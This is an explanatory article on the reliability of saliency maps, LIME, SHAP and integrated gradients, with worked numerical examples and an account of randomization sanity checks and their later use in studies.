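# The reliability of post-hoc attribution methods: saliency maps, LIME and SHAP

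## What do saliency maps, LIME and SHAP compute?

Post-hoc attribution methods score each input feature of a machine-learning model by how much it mattered to one of the model's outputs. A feature may be a pixel in a photograph, a word in an email or the income on a loan application, and its score is called an *attribution*. *Post-hoc* means that the scoring happens after training and plays no part in how the model reaches its output. The attributions for an image's pixels make up a *saliency map*, usually shown as a heat map. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are among the best-known tools and work on almost any kind of model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) lists clinical trials, intensive-care alerts and cancer diagnosis among the uses of SHAP and of integrated gradients,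 a related method for neural networks.

The demand for such scores comes from the size and structure of modern models. A linear credit-scoring model has one coefficient per feature, so the effect of an extra thousand pounds of income is easy to calculate. A neural network has no such list of coefficients. It passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) trained deliberately plain classifiers on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and even these had between 0.9 and 1.4 million parameters. No single parameter represents a recognisable feature such as a wheel or a beak. Nearly a decade later, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients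 Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) still described the inner workings of deep networks as largely unknown.

An attribution method reduces a single prediction to one number per feature, without changing the model's parameters. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, describes a case where this would help. In one medical dataset, the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis in both the training and test data. A model that relied on the ID would pass every accuracy check and then fail in a new hospital. A list of the features behind a few predictions would reveal the problem by showing "patient ID" near the top.

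### Gradients and the maps built on them

Write $f(x)$ for the model's output on an input $x$ with $d$ features: the score for "dog", say, or the estimated risk of default. The oldest saliency map for deep image classifiers comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They began with a linear model, where the size of each coefficient ranks the pixels. A network is not linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the coefficients of that function are the network's derivatives at the image:

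$$\text{gradient}_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient measures how fast the output would change if feature $i$ changed by a tiny amount. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to compute derivatives when training a network, finds the derivatives for all features in a single backward pass, so the map takes very little compute. For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels. Taking absolute values discards the sign, so increasing the value of a bright pixel may lower the score.

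A common variant multiplies each derivative by the feature's own value:

$$\text{gradient} \times \text{input}_i(x) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, this product of coefficient and value is exactly what the feature adds to the total. In an image, multiplying by the value also gives any pixel with value zero a score of zero, regardless of how that pixel affects the network's output.

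Raw gradient maps tend to look speckled. *SmoothGrad* (2017) deals with this by adding random noise to the image many times over and averaging the resulting maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write it for any map $E$ and for $N$ noise vectors $g_n$, each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\text{SmoothGrad}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} E(x + g_n)$$

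Because $E$ can be any map, the same averaging works on top of other gradient methods.

Guided Backpropagation, due to Springenberg and colleagues, alters the backward pass itself. Ordinary backpropagation lets a signal back through a ReLU only if the number $z$ that entered the ReLU on the forward pass was positive. Guided Backpropagation adds the condition that the returning signal $r$ must be positive too:

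$$r_{\text{below}} = r_{\text{above}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[r_{\text{above}} > 0]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The resulting maps are crisper than plain gradients, and *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) shows the two side by side. But because the second condition removes part of the signal at successive layers, the result is no longer the derivative of $f$, and it is much harder to state what it measures.

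Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), stops short of the pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a set of coarse grids $A^k$, each a record of where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the class score over each grid's $Z$ positions to get a weight $\alpha_k$, adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part:

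$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{Grad-CAM}_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Grad-CAM then enlarges the small grid to the size of the image, so its maps show soft blobs. *Guided Grad-CAM* multiplies the enlarged map, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

### Integrated gradients

All of these maps depend on derivatives at or very near the input, and a derivative can vanish where a feature plainly matters. A network may be so sure of "dog" already that no small change to any pixel moves the score. The usual name for this is *saturation*. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, respond by comparing the input with a *baseline* $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of every feature. For images they suggest an all-black picture. Their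 method walks in a straight line from baseline to input, collects the derivative at every step and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice a sum over 20 to 300 points along the line replaces the integral.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for this formula from axioms, or properties any attribution ought to have, because they could not find a decisive experiment. The standard test is to blank out the top-scoring pixels and see whether the output falls, but it may fall either because those pixels mattered or because the network was not trained on images with missing pixels. Their best-known axiom requires that if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. Plain gradients and Guided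 Backpropagation both violate this axiom.

They also proved that, among methods that integrate derivatives along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line always treats interchangeable features alike. The importance of this uniqueness is debatable. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they provide four replacement sets of axioms that single out the method within a stated class. In every version, the user must still choose the baseline, and a black baseline gives black pixels no credit.

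### LIME

LIME needs no derivatives and no access to the network's insides. It needs only the ability to submit inputs and read off outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues first re-describe the input in terms a person can follow, as a list of parts that are present (1) or absent (0). For text the parts are words; for images they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and "absent" means greyed out. LIME then does the following:

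1. It generates a few thousand variants of the input with random parts switched off.
2. It runs the model on each variant $z$ and records the output $f(z)$.
3. It weights each variant by its closeness to the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$, the *kernel width*, sets how far the neighbourhood reaches.
4. It fits a linear model $g$ to these outputs by weighted least squares.

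In symbols, with $z'$ for the variant's list of ones and zeros, LIME picks the $g$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where the penalty $\Omega$ keeps the number of features in $g$ small enough to read. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions.

LIME's scores therefore describe a simple model that approximates the complicated one near the input being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues describe two ways this approximation can fail. First, the simple model's features may not capture what the complicated model responds to. A classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the tint of the whole picture, which a list of present and absent patches can't express. Second, if the complicated model is strongly nonlinear even near the input, no linear model will fit it well, though the size of the error can serve as a warning.

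### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

SHAP borrows its arithmetic from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how players who earn a payoff together should divide it, given what each possible subset of them could have earned alone. Let $v(S)$ be the payoff of subset $S$. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

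where $N$ is the set of all $d$ players. The formula looks worse than it is. Let the players enter a room one at a time, note how much the payoff rises when $i$ walks in, and average that rise over every possible order of entry.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. The difficulty is $v(S)$. A model trained on income, age and debt cannot run on income alone, so something has to fill the empty slots. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the output one would expect given the known features. To compute it they usually assume that the features are independent of one another, which allows them to fill the gaps from other people's records:

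$$v(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$$

Here $b$ runs over $n$ rows of *background data*, SHAP's version of a baseline. The input $(x_S, b_{\bar S})$ takes the features in $S$ from the applicant and the rest from row $b$. Some of these combinations are unrealistic, such as an age of 19 with forty years of employment. An input like this is *off-distribution*, meaning it is unlike anything the model receives in use. Sundararajan and colleagues speculated early on that such inputs would produce artefacts in Shapley scores.

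The exact sum runs over every subset of features, about a million of them for 20 features. Lundberg and Lee's shortcut, *Kernel SHAP*, turns it into a regression of the LIME kind. Switch random sets of features off, record $v$, and fit a linear model with no penalty term and with the weight

$$\pi(z') = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)}$$

for a variant that keeps $|z'|$ of the $d$ features. With ten features, a variant that keeps one or nine of them weighs 0.1, and a variant that keeps five weighs about 0.0014. The variants that keep everything or nothing have infinite weight, which forces the fit to match the model exactly at both ends. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with every subset included, the coefficients *are* the Shapley values. In use the program samples some of the subsets and gets an estimate.

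For a linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$ with independent features, the SHAP value of feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i - \text{average of } x_i)$. An applicant with average income therefore gets an income attribution of zero, however large the model's weight on income.

Lundberg and Lee also present a uniqueness theorem. Among explanations that assign one number to each feature and add them up, only Shapley values have three properties. First, the numbers, plus a constant for the output when no feature is known, sum to the model's output for the case at hand. Second, a missing feature scores zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, that feature's score does not fall. The theorem assumes a fixed way of filling in values for unknown features, but does not specify which way to use. Different background data can therefore change the scores for the same prediction.

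### Completeness and linearity

Two properties come up again and again in arguments about these methods. Bilodeau and colleagues define both in a form that covers a single baseline input and a whole background set alike. With $\mu$ for the baseline distribution and $\phi_j$ for the attribution to feature $j$, a method has *completeness* if

$$\sum_{j}\phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

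A complete method's attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. Integrated gradients satisfy this by the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change in the output. Shapley values satisfy it because, whatever order the features enter in, the successive changes add up to the whole payoff. Plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM lack this property. Its appeal is clearest when the output is itself a quantity, such as the insurance premium Sundararajan and colleagues mention, which a complete method splits into parts with nothing left over.

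Bilodeau and colleagues call an attribution method *linear* if, for any model without interactions, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, it gives feature $j$ the same attribution as it would for $f_j$ alone. Sundararajan and colleagues call a method linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of its attributions for each network. Integrated gradients and SHAP are linear in both senses.

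Linearity and completeness together uniquely determine the attributions for an additive model. Linearity lets us treat each feature separately, and completeness then sets feature $j$'s score to $f_j(x_j)$ minus the average of $f_j$ over the baseline.

### A worked example

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with a one-variable network that rises with its input up to 1 and stays flat after that. Adding a second feature gives a model small enough to work through by hand:

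$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, 1) + 0.5\,x_2$$

For example, a loan score might depend on $x_1$, the applicant's years in her current job, of which only the first counts, and $x_2$, a measure of her savings. The applicant is at $(2, 1)$ and the baseline is $(0, 0)$. The model scores the applicant 1.5 and the baseline 0.

The gradient is $(0, 0.5)$. Its first component is zero because the first term is flat at two years. Multiplying that component by its input gives $2 \times 0 = 0$. Gradient times input therefore does not solve the problem of saturation here, although Adebayo and colleagues note that it "can address" it.

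Integrated gradients follows the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(2,1)$. The model's slope in $x_1$ is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives $x_1$ a score of 1. The slope in $x_2$ is 0.5 along the whole path and the distance is 1, so $x_2$ scores 0.5. The Shapley calculation uses four model outputs: 0 with neither feature, 1 with $x_1$ alone, 0.5 with $x_2$ alone and 1.5 with both. Whichever feature enters first, $x_1$ adds 1 and $x_2$ adds 0.5, so the Shapley values are the same as the integrated gradients scores. The two methods must agree here because the model is additive and both methods are complete and linear.

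LIME's scores depend on how it samples. Suppose it samples numerical values around the applicant and weights them by a bell curve centred on $x_1 = 2$ with standard deviation $s$. The score for $x_1$ is then the slope of the best straight line through a function that rises and then goes flat. For $s = 0.5$, almost all the weight lies on the flat part and the slope is 0.02. The slope is 0.16 for $s = 1$ and 0.31 for $s = 2$, and it approaches 0.5 as $s$ grows. SmoothGrad with noise of the same standard deviation gives the same numbers, because under bell-curve weights the slope of the best line equals the average derivative. If LIME instead used present-or-absent features, with absence meaning the baseline value, a linear model would fit the four outputs above perfectly and the scores would be $(1, 0.5)$ at any width, as long as the penalty left both features in.

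| Method | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ | What the $x_1$ score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.5 | effect of a tiny change at two years |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0.5 | that effect, times two |
| SmoothGrad, $s = 1$ | 0.16 | 0.5 | average slope over noisy copies of the applicant |
| LIME on numerical values, $s = 1$ | 0.16 | 0.5 | slope of the best line near two years |
| LIME on numerical values, $s = 2$ | 0.31 | 0.5 | slope of the best line over a wider range |
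| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0.5 | total gain between zero years and two |
| Shapley value | 1 | 0.5 | average gain from adding the feature to the baseline |

Each of these values is calculated correctly. Zero is the right answer if the applicant wants to know whether another year in the job would raise her score, and 1 is the right answer if she wants to know how much her time in the job has added compared with somebody who has just started. Either value would mislead her if she took it as the answer to the other question. A person who sees "importance: 1" or "importance: 0" on a screen can misread it if they don't know which comparison produced it. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that puts the methods into one notation, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution depends on assumptions and that every study should report its own.

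Complete and linear methods can also disagree when features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients assigns it all the credit, $(1, 0)$. Shapley values split the credit evenly, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, because raising either feature alone leaves the output at 0. They conceded that preferring one result to the other seemed "somewhat subjective".

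### Faithful and plausible

An attribution is *faithful* if it reflects what the model does and *plausible* if it looks sensible to a person, and it can have either property without the other.

An explanation's plausibility doesn't show whether it describes the model accurately. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it got 94 per cent of held-out posts right. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from email headers. These words are an absurd way to recognise an atheist, but the explanation was apparently right about the classifier, because "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The explanation was therefore useful despite being implausible. A plausible but inaccurate explanation is more dangerous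 because nothing about it looks wrong. For example, a map that neatly outlines a dog will satisfy most viewers even if the network's classification depended on the lawn.

Some of the early evidence for these methods mainly concerns plausibility. *SmoothGrad* reports that averaging improves the "visual coherence" of maps. Another common test measures how much of the attribution falls inside a human-drawn box around the object. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to that test with a picture of a cabbage butterfly, where the network's evidence may well include the leaf the insect sits on. If it does, a faithful map would score lower for highlighting the leaf.

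Faithfulness is harder to measure because the correct attributions are unknown for most real models. Axioms such as completeness rule out some errors but don't identify the correct attributions. For example, integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy completeness on $\min(x_1, x_2)$ and still disagree.

### What "reliable" can mean

Researchers have therefore asked narrower questions about these methods, each with its own sense of "reliable". The most basic is whether an attribution depends on the model. A *randomization test* checks this by replacing the network's weights with random numbers; if the map barely changes, it can hardly describe what the network learned. A more demanding question is whether attributions support correct inferences, so that someone who sees a score of 0 or 1 for $x_1$ can predict what the model will do when $x_1$ changes. A third is whether methods agree,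 since two methods applied to the same prediction can rank the features differently. A fourth is whether the methods resist concealment when the party supplying the explanation wants to hide, for instance, that the model decides by race. The last is whether attributions are useful to people, which researchers test in experiments with users. Seeing attributions may help users catch more of a model's errors, or may simply make them trust it more.

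## Do saliency maps change when a network's weights are randomized?

Some saliency maps change as soon as a network's weights are randomized, and others hardly change at all. Adebayo and colleagues introduced the randomization test in 2018. In one example, they used an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. They computed its Guided Backpropagation map for one child's X-ray, replaced every weight in the network with a random number, and computed the map again. The two maps are virtually indistinguishable, although the randomized network could no longer estimate age.

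### The reasoning behind the test

A saliency map depends on at most three things: the picture, the network's weights and its *architecture*, meaning the number, type and arrangement of its layers. Training changes only the weights, so the weights hold everything the network has learned. Write $E(x;\theta)$ for the map that a method produces for picture $x$ and weights $\theta$. If

$$E(x;\theta_{\text{trained}}) \approx E(x;\theta_{\text{random}})$$

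for picture after picture, then what the map displays comes from the picture and the architecture. The same map would have appeared before training began.

Suppose one network has learned to judge age from the growth plates in a child's hand, and another with the same architecture has learned to read a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays. A method that produces the same map for both cannot help tell them apart. Adebayo and colleagues therefore consider such a method unsuitable for debugging a model, finding outliers in the data or explaining the relation the model has learned between inputs and outputs.

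Adebayo and colleagues would accept a map that depends only on the network's architecture for tasks where knowledge of the architecture is enough. Other researchers have used networks with random weights to remove noise from pictures and to fill in missing parts, so the architecture alone already favours some patterns over others. Such a map could help an engineer understand these built-in biases, but it would not explain to a doctor why the network estimated a particular child's age as eleven.

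### How the weights were destroyed

The main experiment used Inception v3, a widely distributed network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network's top five guesses included the correct label for 93.9 per cent of test images. Adebayo and colleagues also trained two small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing in the same format. One had two convolutional layers and reached 99.2 per cent test accuracy. The other consisted of three fully connected layers and reached 98.7 per cent on the digits.

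Their principal procedure, *cascading randomization*, works from the output back towards the input:

1. Compute the map for one picture and one class with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random draws, and compute the map for the same picture and class again.
3. Keep those weights random, randomize the next block of layers down as well, and compute the map once more.
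4. Continue until the whole network is random, comparing each new map with the original.

For Inception v3 this takes 17 steps. Each step redraws all of a block's filter weights, its biases, and the batch-normalization variables that rescale the numbers passing through a layer. The new values were drawn from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with its tails cut off. According to the paper's appendix, draws from a uniform distribution gave the same results.

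Randomizing the output layer, the first step of the cascade, makes the network useless as a classifier. The lower layers still detect the edges, textures and shapes they learned, but the output layer now combines these detections at random, so the score for "junco" is unrelated to whether the image shows a junco. A map that explains the junco score should already look different. A map that changes only much later in the cascade depends on the general-purpose filters near the input and hardly at all on the layers that distinguish classes.

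A cascade can't isolate the effect of a lower layer, because the layers above it are already random. Adebayo and colleagues therefore ran a second version, *independent randomization*, in which they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained.

### Measuring whether two maps are alike

Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps using four numerical measures as well as visual inspection. Judging by eye alone whether two maps match is risky, because the concern is that maps can look convincing without being accurate.

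Two of them are versions of Spearman's rank correlation. It orders all $n$ pixels by score in each map and compares the two orders. If $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s positions in the two orders, and no scores are tied, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The *signed* version ranks pixels by their raw scores, which puts strongly negative pixels near the bottom. The *absolute* version ranks them by magnitude, so such pixels rank near the top with the strongly positive ones.

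A small invented example shows how far the two can diverge. Take a map of six pixels, the first four on a bird and the last two on the sky:

| | Bird 1 | Bird 2 | Bird 3 | Bird 4 | Sky 1 | Sky 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Randomized network | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.7 | −0.6 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

The two maps differ only in the signs of two scores, so the absolute correlation is 1. When the signs are included, the second pixel moves from last place to second, the third moves from second place to last, and the correlation falls to 0.09. A heat map that shows only the size of each score would look the same both times, even though half the bird's pixels have switched between counting for the class and counting against it.

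The third measure is the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which engineers use to judge how closely a compressed picture resembles the original. It slides a small window, here five pixels wide, over both maps and compares the patches $a$ and $b$ inside it:

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is a patch's average, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance of the two patches, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The value is 1 when the patches are identical and falls when their average brightness differs or when their light and dark pixels lie in different places. The score for the pair of maps is the average over all windows.

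The fourth measure compares *histograms of gradients* (HOGs). "Gradient" here means the change in brightness from one pixel of the map to the next, not the network's derivatives. The method divides the map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels and records the direction and sharpness of the brightness changes in each cell. The result roughly describes the outlines in the map, and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two such descriptions measures how similar the outlines are. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM and HOGs only for ImageNet, because both suit natural photographs better than small digits on a black field.

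Adebayo and colleagues also applied these measures to unrelated maps. Across 50 ImageNet pictures, the average similarity between a gradient map and pure noise was within 0.002 of zero on all four measures. The highest value in any of these trials was 0.078, for the HOG comparison of two noise images. A similarity of 0.5 is therefore not an artifact of how the measures are calculated. However, two maps of the same bird may both follow its outline for reasons unrelated to the weights, and the comparison with noise doesn't account for this. It provides a baseline, but they set no threshold above it at which a method fails.

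### What happened to each method

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test. Their maps changed drastically as soon as the output layer was randomized, and they stayed different and suitably noisy as the randomization moved down the network.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the randomization test. In their maps of a junco photograph, the bird stayed clearly visible even as successive layers above the input were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that both methods are insensitive to the weights in the higher layers, which distinguish a junco from a dog. Their maps were also among the sharpest and most attractive in the comparison, so anyone choosing a method by appearance would have been drawn to them.

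Integrated gradients and gradient times input fall between these groups, and their results depend on the measure. The bird remained recognisable in their maps after many blocks of randomization, and the absolute rank correlation, SSIM and the HOG comparison all stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. In the six-pixel example, too, the large scores stay on the bird, but their signs are unrelated to the trained network's.

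The scores that integrated gradients produces therefore depend on the weights, but the picture a person sees may hardly change. A map drawn in a single colour, from pale for small scores to dark for large ones, hides the change, whereas one with different colours for positive and negative scores can reveal it. Adebayo and colleagues took the mismatch between the scores and their appearance as evidence that visual inspection cannot distinguish two networks with the same architecture and very different weights. The result also extends beyond the two methods, because in a ReLU network without bias terms, gradient times input gives the same scores as DeepLIFT and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), two other popular ways of passing a score back through the layers.

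In 2018 a conference reviewer asked whether Adebayo and colleagues' Guided Backpropagation code was correct. The reviewer also noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps in the submitted draft looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the Guided Backpropagation maps beside them. This should be impossible, because Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, and in one figure the Grad-CAM map was zero in the top left corner while the product was not. In 2020 Adebayo and colleagues posted a revised version of the paper, noting that they had updated the Guided Backpropagation experiments because of a bug and that the results and conclusions remained the same. They did not specify in the note whether this bug had caused the identical maps. The reported failure of Guided Grad-CAM deserves more caution than that of Guided Backpropagation, because a correct product must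 be zero wherever the Grad-CAM map is zero, and the Grad-CAM map changes when the weights are randomized.

### Networks that have learned shuffled labels

A network with random weights is an extreme comparison, since nobody would deploy one. The *label randomization test* instead compares two trained networks. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that one sandal might be labeled "shirt" and the next "coat", and trained a new network on the shuffled data. No rule connects these pictures to their labels, so the network can fit the training data only by memorizing each picture's label.

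Networks of this size can memorize shuffled labels. Training continued until accuracy on the shuffled training set passed 95 per cent, while accuracy on new pictures stayed at chance, which is one in ten with ten classes. The test compares this network's map for a picture with the map from a network trained on the true labels. If the maps match, the method is insensitive to whether the network has learned what distinguishes a sandal from a shirt.

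Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on the two small networks, using MNIST and Fashion MNIST. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps again differed substantially between training on true labels and training on random ones. For a handwritten zero, the maps from integrated gradients, gradient times input and Guided Backpropagation still showed the zero even when the network had memorized random labels. A viewer would probably have taken such a map as evidence that the network had learned which strokes identify a zero, although it had not.

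This is weaker evidence than the weight test provides. One reviewer pointed out that the features that help a network classify a picture may also help it memorize the picture, and still wanted a fuller discussion of the problem after reading the reply. In MNIST, for example, the background is uniformly black, so a network that memorizes an arbitrary label for one particular zero can use little besides the strokes. A faithful map of that network might well show the zero. The test does show that nobody can tell from such a map whether the network has learned a general rule or memorized individual labels.

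### What a result permits

Adebayo and colleagues claim less for their tests than later citations sometimes suggest. If a method's maps do not change when the weights or labels are randomized, the method is unsuitable for tasks that depend on them. The paper is presented as a step towards stricter evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Passing the tests does not show that a method's explanations are good, since, as a reviewer pointed out, the checks can only identify bad ones.

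A method can pass the randomization test without explaining anything. Suppose a method used the network's weights to seed a random-number generator and coloured the pixels with the output. Its maps would change completely whenever a single weight changed, so it would pass with a near-perfect score, but the user would learn nothing from them about the picture or the prediction. Gradients and Grad-CAM are far better than that, but the randomization test does not show that they are.

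Critics have questioned the results for methods that failed the weight-randomization test as well as for those that passed. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), for instance, argue that the tasks used in the experiments confound some of the conclusions.

### The test in use in 2026

The weight test is now a standard part of evaluating new methods. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, call it the Model Parameter Randomisation Test and describe it as highly recognised. Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, reports 168 such checks and 21,600 other evaluations of the maps from a compact classifier for medical images. Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, include sanity checks with a tool that applies gradient times input and integrated gradients to weather and ocean forecasts. The tool ranks input variables by their total absolute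 scores. On photographs, the absolute scores of integrated gradients changed least under randomization, so the absolute version of the test is the relevant one for a ranking like this.

A study of crop disease gives a full set of numbers. Saini and Manikandan (2026), in *FedXCrop*, trained a small image network, MobileNetV2, to recognise 38 classes of healthy and diseased leaves, and it got 99.38 per cent of test pictures right. They then randomized it in a cascade from the output layer down. For 40 pictures of apple leaves, they measured the average rank correlation between the original maps and the new ones:

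| Layers random so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 0.392 | 0.746 |
| and the last feature block (18) | 0.365 | 0.808 |
| and blocks 14–17 | 0.291 | 0.321 |
| and blocks 10–13 | 0.145 | 0.234 |
| and blocks 6–9 | 0.178 | 0.202 |
| and blocks 0–5 (whole network) | 0.177 | 0.256 |

Grad-CAM's correlation drops to 0.39 at the first step. It stays above zero partly because Grad-CAM is still adding up the trained grids, and only the weight given to each grid has become random. SmoothGrad's correlation is still 0.81 after two steps, when the network can no longer classify anything, and it collapses only when blocks 14 to 17 become random.

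Saini and Manikandan conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails, and that low-level image structure determines much of its map whatever the classifier has learned. The first two rows support only the narrower claim that its maps depend little on the output layer and the last block. The blocks below were still trained, and randomizing four of them lowered the correlation to 0.32. With the whole network randomized, the correlations for the two methods are fairly close, at 0.18 and 0.26, and the sample covers a single crop. The SmoothGrad maps also contain only absolute values, so they could not have shown sign changes like those seen with integrated gradients.

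The randomization check still affected how Saini and Manikandan could interpret their other results. They had also measured how often the highest-scoring pixel fell on diseased tissue, which they located by its colour. For the centrally trained network, this happened in 61.6 per cent of pictures with SmoothGrad and 32.0 per cent with Grad-CAM, against 15.6 per cent by chance. They warn readers to interpret SmoothGrad's higher score with caution, because a diseased spot is also a patch of strong contrast in colour and texture, and a method that mainly follows the picture would land on it whether or not the network had used it.

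Guided Backpropagation, which failed the 2018 randomization tests most clearly, still does well on other measures. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) propose new saliency methods that split a trained ReLU network into two networks with no negative weights and compute maps from the parts. They compared these with a dozen or so older methods on 566 ImageNet pictures. One measure was *pixel flipping*, a form of the standard test that blanks out the top-scoring pixels. A higher number means the class score drops faster. On the ResNet18 network, with up to a fifth of the pixels replaced, Guided Backpropagation scored 1.757, the highest of any method compared. Integrated gradients scored 1.226 and a random map 1.067.

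Tuning may explain part of the lead, since Zimmermann and Loho chose the best layer for Guided Backpropagation on separate pictures and did not do so for integrated gradients. But the high score does not contradict the failure under randomization, because pixel flipping tests only the trained network. A map that follows the outline of a bird will usually cover pixels the network relies on, so blanking them will lower the network's score for "bird", even if an untrained network would have produced the same outline.

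## Why do some maps barely depend on the weights?

A saliency map for a photo of a bird can show the bird's outline even when the network's weights are random. Convolution, multiplication by the input and altered backpropagation rules can each cause this. The causes vary by method, and some methods have more than one.

### Convolution responds to edges

A convolutional layer slides the same small set of weights, a *filter*, across the whole picture. Adebayo and colleagues analysed about the smallest network of this kind, with one 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU at each position and an output that adds up the results. A one-dimensional version shows the same behaviour. Take a row of six pixels, black on the left and white on the right:

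$$x = (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1)$$

A filter $(a, b)$ turns each pair of neighbours into a number $z_k = a x_k + b x_{k+1}$. The output is the sum of the $z_k$ after the ReLU. Each inner pixel belongs to two pairs, so its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = a\cdot\mathbf{1}[z_i \ge 0] + b\cdot\mathbf{1}[z_{i-1} \ge 0]$$

The formula follows Adebayo and colleagues in counting the ReLU's slope at exactly zero as 1. The pixel's brightness appears only in the formula's two conditions, which indicate whether each neighbouring ReLU is on or off.

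With the filter $(1, -1)$, the five pairs give $z = (0, 0, -1, 0, 0)$, so the only ReLU that is off is the one whose pair straddles the edge. With $(2, -3)$ they give $(0, 0, -3, -1, -1)$, and every ReLU from the edge rightwards is off. The gradients are:

| Filter | Pixel 2 (black) | Pixel 3 (black, at the edge) | Pixel 4 (white, at the edge) | Pixel 5 (white) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, -1)$ | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
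| $(2, -3)$ | −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The scores differ, but the edge stands out under both filters. The gradient is constant within an evenly lit stretch, where all the ReLUs are in the same state, but it can change at an edge because the ReLUs can change state there.

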